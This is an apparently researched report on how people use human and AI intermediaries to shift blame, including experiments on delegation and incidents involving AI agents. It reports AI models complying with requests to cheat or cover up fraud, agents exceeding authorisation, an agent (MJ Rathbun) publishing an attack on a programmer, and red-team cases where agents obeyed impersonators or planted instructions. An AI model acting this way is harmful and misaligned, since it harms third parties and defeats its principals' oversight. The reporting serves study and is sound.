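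On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail from the exchanges and funding it with money from Congress, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Brokers would report much the same data as before. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) adds that firms would have to keep most of the clocks they use to record trading within 50 milliseconds of official time. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second can send 50 in that interval, so even a complete record may not show which of two firms acted first.

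### Did the rule work, and would it work elsewhere?

The rule made naked access illegal, which was a large change if Aite's estimates were even roughly right. Its effect on errors and manipulation is much harder to judge. The SEC forecast fewer mistaken orders and less risk of a fault spreading through the markets. The Knight and Lek cases show that a broker's checks can fail or be relaxed, but enforcement cases cannot show how many bad orders the checks have blocked.

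A good test would compare brokers that had offered naked access with brokers that had not, before and after July 2011. It would also have to separate the rule's effects from those of the new limits on price swings that followed the brief market crash of May 2010. Lee, Aite's analyst, argued in *Land of Sponsored Access* that regulation alone cannot remove all systemic risk.

The SEC could at least require checks on every order, because there are few ways into the market. Just 29 exchanges and associations currently manage the audit trail, and an exchange accepts orders only from registered brokers. A trading firm that one broker turns away has to find another, which has the same duties and can also lose its licence. On the open internet, anyone can run a program that contacts a website directly, without needing a licensed firm to vouch for it.

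Stock orders are also unusually easy to check. Each one specifies a security, a quantity and usually a price, so software can compare it with a limit in microseconds. When a program writes emails, fills in forms and hires people, its actions have no such standard format, and a gatekeeper would have to work out what the program was trying to do before checking them.

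## Do people behave worse when someone or something else acts for them?

A front can make crime profitable for a principal who thinks only about penalties and fees. But most people also dislike cheating, or being seen to cheat, and economists have run experiments to test whether an intermediary weakens this restraint. Many of these experiments use versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another who has no say. In the versions with punishment, the players who punish can see who made each decision, so if an intermediary still protects the principal, it cannot be because the punishers don't know who did what.

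### Human intermediaries

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who would give the least, according to a review of this work in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

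In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured who gets the blame. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the two receivers. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

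When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. The total taken from both was similar (5.0 and 5.3 points), so delegation moved most of the punishment to B without reducing it. Only 17% of players delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, compared with 56% when they could. A also earned the most by delegating, with an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly.

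Yet the receivers were no worse off when A could delegate. Where punishment was possible, 39% of groups ended with the unfair split if A could delegate and 38% if A could not, because many Bs chose to be fair. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) found that people who kept the decision for themselves gave less than agents did. Someone who wants the money has little reason to hand the decision to an agent who might be generous. Delegation seems to hurt the victim mainly when the principal can pick a compliant agent, as in Hamman's experiments, and people who recruit fronts can usually do that.

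A principal can shift blame even to an intermediary with no real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that receivers punished the principal less, and the intermediary more, when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes than when the principal chose directly. A nominee director who only signs what the owner sends may attract blame in the same way.

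In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), player A had $10 to split with a poorer player but could instead sell the right to split it to a completely passive intermediary, who could not refuse. A fourth player could then take money from A, and took an average of $5.22 when A kept the whole $10 and $4.30 when A sold the right for $10, although the poorer player got nothing in either case. This 18% reduction is much smaller than the 69% in Zurich, probably because the intermediary had made no decision and the fourth player could not punish anyone else.

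The effect also depended on how much A made and how the game was set up. When A made $7, the average punishment was almost identical with and without a sale. In a variant where players took money from the receiver, using a third party made no clear difference. In another, with 24 participants, A could order the intermediary to take the receiver's money and hand it over. This variant is the closest to using a front. Using the intermediary lowered the punishment for making $10 from $7.67 to $6.38, but there was no consistent reduction for smaller gains.

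An intermediary who only announces an unfair decision can increase the punishment for it. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how money would be split. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson, rather than the decision maker, announced an unfair split.

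### Vague instructions to a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) replaced the human intermediary with a machine. They ran 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants in total according to a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*). In the basic task, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents for a 6.

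In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to four groups. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The second group told a machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls, and about 75% asked for honest reports. The third group trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports: always accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six. About 50% chose the accurate set. The last group set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and about 15% chose full accuracy.

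Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people find it morally uncomfortable to see themselves as dishonest. To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to write down that a 1 should become a 6. A person who turns a dial towards profit never has to name a false number and can think of the lie as the machine's method. Henry II was similarly vague when he complained about Becket, though he had to rely on his barons to work out what he wanted.

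Vagueness cannot explain everything, because honesty also fell by 20 percentage points among people who wrote explicit rules. The researchers had not expected this.

The dial result may also exaggerate how much people cheated, because six of the seven positions counted as cheating, including the middle one, which some people may have seen as a reasonable compromise. But changing the labels made no real difference, and the findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead. Choosing the most extreme setting is also harder to excuse. The Max Planck Institute says over 84% of people were dishonest with the dial, and between a third and a half of these cheated to the fullest extent. So more than a quarter of those who used the dial asked for maximum profit, while only about 5% of people cheated at all when they reported for themselves.

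That 5% may be unusually low, because participants knew the die rolls appeared on a screen where researchers could check them. People tend to report more honestly in that situation than when they roll a real die in private. In a fully private task, the gap between cheating in person and cheating through a machine might be smaller.

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction was on offer, and those who did were about as dishonest as before. This suggests that people will take advantage of a vague way to give orders but do not seek one out. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let principals claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. That will be hard with AI agents, because much of their appeal is that people can set a goal and leave the details to the software.

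### Who refuses a dishonest request?

People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, as they would a human assistant. In the next set of experiments, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report die rolls on their behalf. By their own account, they asked for some cheating in about 25% of cases. There was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

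In a similar experiment on tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, knowing that a 35% tax would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%. The difference is small for one person but would add up over a whole tax system.

Human and machine agents differed far more than the instructions they were given. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them up to 50 cents for doing what the principal wanted. When the principal wanted full cheating, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Both kinds of agent almost always complied with honest requests. Wording did not explain the gap, because GPT-4 also carried out requests that people had written for humans, and many humans refused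 requests meant for machines.

Three other models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) also complied with most requests for full cheating. The researchers then tested short messages against dishonesty, called guardrails, which included a general appeal to fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and an outright ban ("you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They placed each message either in the system prompt, which the user does not see, or at the end of the user's instructions.

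GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. In the die-roll task, the three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the ban appeared at the end of the user's instructions. A principal who wants to cheat will not add a ban. A vendor could add one automatically but would have to know the task, since a ban on misreporting die rolls would not prevent cheating on a tax return.

These models are now old. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models, some of them more recent, in a scenario where following instructions to protect a company's profits meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. The four that resisted were OpenAI's o3 and GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating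 in the die-roll task, so a model that will lie about a few cents may still refuse to hide a violent crime.

The researchers developed the scenario using only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may work better on some models than on others. But differences between models do little to stop a determined principal, who can pick whichever model complies. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals chose agents after seeing how the agents had reported earlier rolls. The principals preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

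*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a newer study that included models from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, examined agents that share computer systems and have permission to do more than anyone has asked of them. The agents went beyond their instructions only when the researchers listed the forbidden step among the available actions. When it was listed, a competitive goal led agents to take it, and a stated payoff made them do so more often. Some of the newer models sometimes declined, but not because the step exceeded their instructions. So a principal may still get misconduct from a recent model by setting a competitive goal, without asking for anything improper.

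Neither of the 2026 studies repeated the die-roll or tax task, so they cannot show whether models now comply with requests for petty cheating more or less often. They do show that some models newer than those of 2024 still complied with requests for dishonest or unauthorised acts.

### Do people get less blame when a machine acts for them?

In one version of their game, Bartling and Fischbacher had already let A leave the choice to a computerised die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from A, compared with 4.64 when A chose the unfair split directly. The die protected A less than a human delegate had. But because nobody could punish a die, the total taken from A and B fell from 5.0 points to 3.7, whereas it had not fallen with a human delegate.

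In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) compared human and machine delegates. Participants solved logic puzzles knowing that the result would affect another player's pay. They could use their own score or an agent's. For some the agent was another participant, and for others an algorithm programmed to do as well as the people in the room. The player whose pay was at stake then rewarded or punished them.

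Delegators were treated significantly more leniently after bad results if their agent was a machine rather than a person. After good results, the kind of agent made no difference. Delegators did not seem to expect this leniency, because they were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. Participants met only one kind of agent, so they could not compare the two, and *Hiding Behind Machines* attributes the leniency to a subtle tendency rather than ethical reflection. The harm in this experiment came from mistakes, so the result may not apply to a principal who wants the machine to cheat.

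Other experiments found no such leniency. Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, studied people who made selfish decisions after receiving advice. Observers considered them more responsible when the advice came from an AI than from a human, but punished them equally. Selfish advice reduced the punishment in both cases. People who take advice still make the decision themselves, so there is less room to blame the machine than when they delegate the decision entirely. Feier and colleagues also cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as responsible and guilty as people who shared it with another person.

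Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI system more for wrongdoing when they think it has a humanlike mind. A company might therefore escape some blame by presenting its software as a colleague with a name and opinions, though people who blame the software more do not necessarily blame the company less.

These studies suggest that a principal may get some leniency when a machine makes a mistake. The evidence is weaker for deliberate selfishness, since using a die gave people only partial protection and AI advice protected them no more than human advice did. Courts can also disregard this leniency, because the law determines whose intent matters.

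Delegating to machines can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where group members contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Everyone in that game benefits if the group succeeds, so people may have less to gain from hiding behind an agent.

The same paper cites Cohn and colleagues, who found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person, and that dishonest people preferred the machine. Customers may therefore lie more to a bank or shop that replaces its staff with software.

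### From a few cents to organised crime

The rewards in these experiments were small. The ten die rolls in the Köbis experiments added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who cheated as much as possible earned 60. In Zurich the unfair split was worth four extra points to A, or about $10. Larger sums would increase the temptation, but they would also make the lie feel more serious, and it is hard to know which effect would be stronger. Nobody risked prison, and cheating in the die-roll task took money only from the research budget.

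The samples also have limits. Bartling and Fischbacher used students. Köbis and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people do paid studies, and tried to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. Their sample was broader, but it came from one country and included only people who chose to do small online tasks for money. Köbis and colleagues point out that die-roll cheating predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but these everyday forms of dishonesty are very different from moving stolen money or arming a gang.

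The dial experiment has little bearing on a gang leader, who has already accepted doing wrong and uses a front to avoid arrest. It is more relevant to people who would normally stay honest, such as an employee with a sales target or a shopkeeper filling in a tax return. If AI agents make dishonesty feel less dishonest, some of these people could become principals for the first time.

The results on refusal are more relevant to organised crime, because a criminal who needs human fronts must find people who will agree. The 42% compliance rate is at best a rough guide. Human agents in the experiment were anonymous and would lose a few cents by refusing a stranger, whereas most of the British mules whom Jeffreson and colleagues surveyed knew the person who asked them. But real fronts also risk prosecution, which should make them more reluctant.

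Suppose that a scheme needs three people and that each person approached has a 42% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that the first three all agree is about 7%. At GPT-4's compliance rate of 93%, it would be about 80%. A patient criminal can replace anyone who refuses, and would need to ask about seven people on average to find three who agree. But about four of those seven would have refused, and any of them could go to the police. A program's refusal can expose the scheme only if the vendor keeps a record of the request and somebody reads it.

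## How do AI agents hide the people who run them?

A vendor's records can identify the person running an AI agent only if the vendor sees enough of the agent's work. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Its anonymous operator switched between models from several vendors, so no single company saw all of the agent's work. Outsiders could not establish whether a person had ordered the attack.

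### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of several posts about the case on his blog, The Shamblog, explains that AI tools had been flooding the project with poor code, so it required a person who understood each change to be involved in submitting it. On 10 February Shambaugh closed a request from MJ Rathbun, a step he considered routine.

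The agent searched the internet for information about him and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Some of the details were invented. The agent later posted an apology, but the original post stayed online. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to files, accounts and a schedule so the model can keep working while its operator is away.

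The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun came forward six days after the attack but stayed anonymous. "I'm not going to tell you who I am," they wrote in a statement quoted in Feedbagel's *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*. They described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to a later post on The Shamblog, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. This is a sensible precaution with experimental software, but it also left little on the agent's public accounts to identify the operator.

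The operator claimed to have given the agent very little guidance. They had told it to set its own reminders to look for bugs, submit fixes and answer comments, and to keep a blog so they could follow its progress. Most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. They also said that when the agent told them about the angry reaction, they wrote only "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they kept the agent running for another six days.

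Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator deleted the virtual machine and its server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". The deletion stopped the agent but probably also destroyed the best record of its instructions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

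### Who decided to attack?

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote it or prompted a chatbot to write it. In the first case, the operator may have written combative instructions, or the agent may have made its own instructions more combative over time.

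Some of the evidence comes from the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. It also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. This makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is weak evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent following such an order would also have worked through the night and written at the same speed.

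The gap between 75% and 20% therefore depends mostly on the operator's account and the lack of an obvious motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble. But the operator could have sent it messages throughout those 59 hours, and had good reason to play down their part. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. His odds are the judgement of a well-informed victim. A reader who gives no weight to the operator's account could reasonably put the second possibility much higher than 20%.

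Watching an agent more closely may not reveal whether a person told it what to post. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that whatever an agent posts on its own, an operator could have privately instructed it to post the same text at the same time. Outsiders see only the post, so they cannot tell which happened. Both explanations are therefore always possible, though one can still be much more likely than the other.

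Response time can sometimes help show whether a person directed an agent's action. If the agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction, it more likely acted alone, but a slow response proves nothing. Even a fast response doesn't rule out earlier instructions, because an operator could have told the agent in advance to retaliate against anyone who rejected its code.

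An experiment with similar agents gives some reason to doubt that MJ Rathbun acted alone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents on OpenClaw and found that they rarely took initiative without explicit instructions and kept asking for details even when told to act autonomously. However, the scheduling tools were faulty for part of the study, and MJ Rathbun's operator had explicitly told the agent to manage its own reminders and stop asking.

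### Finding the operator

Shambaugh could see the agent's accounts and blog, but they did not name the operator. He found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them. He also could not ask one company to switch such agents off, because OpenClaw runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, with both commercial and open models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that experts at a workshop agreed our ability to identify who is acting online, and for whom, "remains deeply limited". One reason is that login and logging systems are designed as if an identifiable human were behind each action.

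Sometimes the operator has to identify itself. After agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company announced the intrusion, and five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

An agent's writing style could help investigators connect its posts, but they would still have to find out who runs it. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) tested software that guesses which account wrote a text. The software was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, compared with 45.8% on Reddit, where most users are human.

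Responsibility is also spread over several parties. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law, lists the company that trains the model, the host that sets its system instructions, the developer who adds prompts and tools, and the user. Each shapes what the agent does, so each can blame the others. The paper describes the providers as "obscured in the shadow".

The evidence is just as scattered. In the MJ Rathbun case, each vendor could have seen only the requests sent to its own models. GitHub had a record of the agent's public actions, and the virtual machine held the agent's instructions and memory. Investigators with legal powers might have reassembled much of this, but only if they knew which vendors to ask and the vendors had kept their logs. After the operator deleted the virtual machine, nobody could check the operator's story against the agent's files.

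### Vague goals and changing instructions

OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a text file called a soul document. MJ Rathbun's described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to have strong opinions, to champion free speech and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the document was. It had none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards, and no instruction to attack anyone.

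An operator who wanted an attack could publish the same soul document afterwards and deny having intended one. The participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiment who turned a dial towards profit were in a similar position, since they never had to state a false number. MJ Rathbun's operator may not have foreseen the attack, but they could no longer plead ignorance once they had heard about it. They then let the agent run for six more days, which is better evidence of their attitude than the soul document.

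A later comment from the agent's GitHub account disputed that its operator was responsible. According to the comment, a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, while an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its instructions. But the operator could also switch the agent off, and eventually did. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) considers whether an operator, developer or vendor can escape legal liability by saying that the machine acted alone.

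The operator may not have written everything in the soul document. OpenClaw agents can rewrite their own instructions, and the standard soul document invites them to do so. The operator said they did not know when the lines about not standing down and free speech had appeared. Spelling mistakes elsewhere in the file suggest a human author, while other lines read like AI writing. Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history, which would have shown when each line was added but might not have shown who wanted it, because an operator can tell an agent to edit the file.

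### Whom does an agent answer to?

*Agents of Chaos* shows that an agent's orders can also come from someone other than its operator. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the study's agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions, but other people could also contact it through email or the chat service Discord.

The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look obviously harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, then disclosed it when asked for the whole email containing it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents tended to serve whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively.

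A researcher also impersonated an agent's owner by changing her display name on Discord. The agent noticed the deception in a channel where it had already dealt with her, because her user ID had not changed. But when she opened a new private channel, it accepted her as the owner. She then got it to delete its memory and instruction files and give her administrative access.

Later she used the same trick to tell the agent that a man with an invented name was planning violence, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Within minutes, people in the lab were asking about the agent's urgent email. A real victim would have seen the agent's name on the message and might have traced it to the agent's owner. The owner, who had known nothing about it, would then have been a front for the impostor.

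In another test, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to it. The researcher could still edit the document, and added "holidays" when agents had to behave in particular ways. When reminded to check the constitution, the agent tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed people from the server after the researcher added them to a list of banned members. Anyone who examined the agent's saved memory would have found a link to instructions that the researcher could change at any time.

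The agent also shared the constitution with a second agent, although nobody had asked it to. A chain of agents can form this way without anyone planning it. If the second agent had caused harm, investigators would have had to work back through both agents to find the person who had edited the document. Srinivasan (2026) notes that interactions between agents are typically opaque, unlogged and hard to reconstruct. A principal who deliberately uses sub-agents is hard to trace for the same reasons.

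Shapira and colleagues set out to find weaknesses, so their results do not show how often agents obey the wrong person. Some attacks failed. One agent detected instructions hidden in code and images, and rejected more than a dozen variations on a fake administrator command. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But Shapira and colleagues argue that part of the problem will remain, because language models receive instructions and other text in the same form and cannot reliably tell them apart.

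### People posing as agents

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days its users had apparently founded a religion, discussed their own consciousness and issued manifestos against humanity. Some of the posts came from people, though many commentators took the activity as a sign of what AI agents do when left alone.

Wiz, a security company, found that the database of the site Moltbook was open to anyone. *Hacking Moltbook*, its report, gives about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. These are a vendor's figures, but they come from the site's own records. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was software or a person. The open database also let outsiders pose as any agent on the site, according to Fortune (2026).

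Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from those directed by people. OpenClaw agents normally check Moltbook at regular intervals of four hours or more, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posted exactly every four hours would score zero. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

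Li classified 54.8% of 9,838 Moltbook accounts with at least five posts as human-influenced, 15.3% as autonomous and 29.9% as unclear. The 54.8% is a share of accounts, not activity, and it includes accounts where a person prompted a real agent. Shambaugh inaccurately cites the study as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots. Li also traced six of the site's most famous phenomena to the accounts that started them. Four appeared to involve people, one grew out of the site's design and one was unclear.

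Li used a forced shutdown of Moltbook to check the timing method. When the site reopened after 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts. Li had also expected promotional language and the owners' profiles to be related to timing, but neither was. He concludes that the three signals measure different kinds of human involvement, but timing could instead be a poor measure. A person can schedule dictated posts at regular intervals, and an agent that crashes will post irregularly.

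AI detection software estimates whether AI wrote a text, but it can't determine whether a person told the AI what to write. GPTZero, which sells such software, examined a small sample in *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts*. It found that AI had written most of the posts, but that the few written by humans drove a disproportionate share of the conversation.

A person who poses as an agent can blame the software for what they say. They may also get more attention, since a declaration of war on humanity is more newsworthy if a machine seems to have written it. Li cites an investigation which found that several of the most widely shared Moltbook screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

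### Organised use and disclosure

Moltbook also has some of the clearest evidence of organised activity. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, examined 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days. It found two coordinated spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute. Li found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, sometimes posting less than a second apart. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell to 0.5%, so a gatekeeper can stop this kind of abuse without knowing who is behind it.

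*When Agents Talk* classified 3,378 posts (about 1.5%) as malicious. Some were attempts to steal passwords, and others contained instructions for agents to install untrusted software or route their traffic through outside servers. An agent that complied could end up working for a stranger without its owner's knowledge, much like the assistant in Arbel and colleagues' story about the household and the defence contractor. The study did not measure how many agents complied.

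Outside Moltbook, there is little public evidence of AI agents hiding the people who run them. *This Hacker Let His Rogue AI Program Do All the Work* (Charles, 2026), an article on a partisan news site, reports that a Chinese hacker used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 companies' websites. That is evidence that one person can now attack on the scale of a gang, but not that the agents helped conceal him. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples of harassment by AI agents (Matias, 2026), so there is probably no well-known systematic count. Any count would also miss cases in which the victim never realised that an agent was involved.

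There is also no good measure of how many agents disclose whom they represent. An account can disclose that it belongs to an agent without naming the operator, as MJ Rathbun's did. The closest figure comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found owner information on all 46,872 Moltbook profiles they collected. Moltbook had users claim their agents through an account on X, formerly Twitter, so this figure is weak evidence of what operators disclose when nobody asks. An X account can also be under a false name, and while the database was open, the owner listed on a profile may not have been the person posting.

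## How do people serve as fronts for AI agents?

An AI agent can draft a contract or apply for a job, but it cannot carry a parcel, hold a passport, serve as a company director or answer to a court for a document it has written. A person can supply the physical labour, verified identity, legal position or signature it lacks, and anyone who investigates later will find that person first. So far, though, most people acting as fronts seem to do so for other people who use AI, and some supposed AI employers are human.

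### Bodies for hire

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes the process. Once a developer connects an agent to the site, the agent can search a directory of people by location and price, message one of them or post a task. The site holds the payment in escrow during the job. The worker uploads a photograph or other proof, and the agent checks it and releases the money.

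In October 2026 someone stood in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." But the $70 offer came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site where he posted it, as Pérez Colomé (2026) reports in *Hire a human*. Another customer paid €9 for someone to walk slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it, and gave no reason in the listing.

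*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) provides the most detailed early evidence on who uses the site. On 20 February, Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 task listings with places for 12,049 workers. The site's server gives each customer an identifier that depends on how they connect. These identifiers showed that 204 listings came through the ordinary website and 99 (32.7%) through programmatic channels, which let software post directly. Yet the site's data labelled 300 of the listings as posted by a human, including all 99 programmatic listings, so workers could not rely on the label to know what was hiring them.

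The 99 listings do not show that AI agents were hiring people on their own initiative, because a person could have written a simple script to post them or approved each step an agent took. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted 20 listings under three names, typically 28 seconds apart. Other listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a person reading the listing would probably have caught. These patterns are good evidence of automation, but they don't establish who chose the tasks. The count also excludes any listings that agents posted through a browser, so 32.7% is a minimum for automated posting and does not measure how many agents acted alone.

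Later evidence suggests that few did. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled "human" and 72 were labelled "agent" or "bot", and the 72 came from only 20 display names. Nobody verifies the labels, but RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé in October that most listings come from people who run or use agents. He is selling a marketplace for AI agents, so he has no obvious reason to understate their role.

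### What the customers wanted

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the listings they considered abusive into six classes. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Class | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
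| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Help with a one-time passcode |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price of $25 per worker that their abstract gives for abuse covers nearly all the listings, including honest ones. In four of the six classes, the median was $13 or less. One listing offered $150 for each verified account at a financial company, which the researchers regard as an attempt to recruit money mules.

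Some of the listings counted as abuse may be harmless. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance listings were for calls to a library, and another was for meeting someone at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. Mehta and Deshkumar include these because someone could use the same method to check when a building is empty or where a person is. Their warning about what the site makes possible is fair, but including such listings makes the counts a poor measure of harm.

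The researchers also tested seven simple screening rules, such as flagging listings that mention account creation, move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram, or offer many places at a low price. The rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers counted 51 as abuse and one as a false alarm. However, their six classes of abuse contain only 35 listings, and two listings may appear twice. The abusive share of the sample could therefore be between about 11% and 17%. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once customers learned which words to avoid.

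Screening each listing separately would also miss a harmful task split into innocent parts. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a hypothetical stalker who asks an AI agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when someone leaves a building, another to photograph an address in the afternoon and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers knows what the information is for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could commit physical crimes through hired people in this way, and criminal law may treat a worker unaware of the plan as an "innocent agent", someone the real offender uses as a tool.

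Both scenarios are hypothetical, but people have long divided up crimes to keep their helpers ignorant, and an agent makes this easier. The marketplace is the only gatekeeper that could notice that three tasks concern the same person. It would have a good chance of noticing if one account posted all three, but a much smaller chance if the agent used several accounts or sites.

### A large directory with few checks on customers

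RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening. By early December 2026 its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles. Far less work is going on than these numbers suggest. In March, according to Becher, about 590,000 people had signed up, but the site's co-founder put completed jobs at only about 5,500. The founder's profile on the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or about four cents per user per month.

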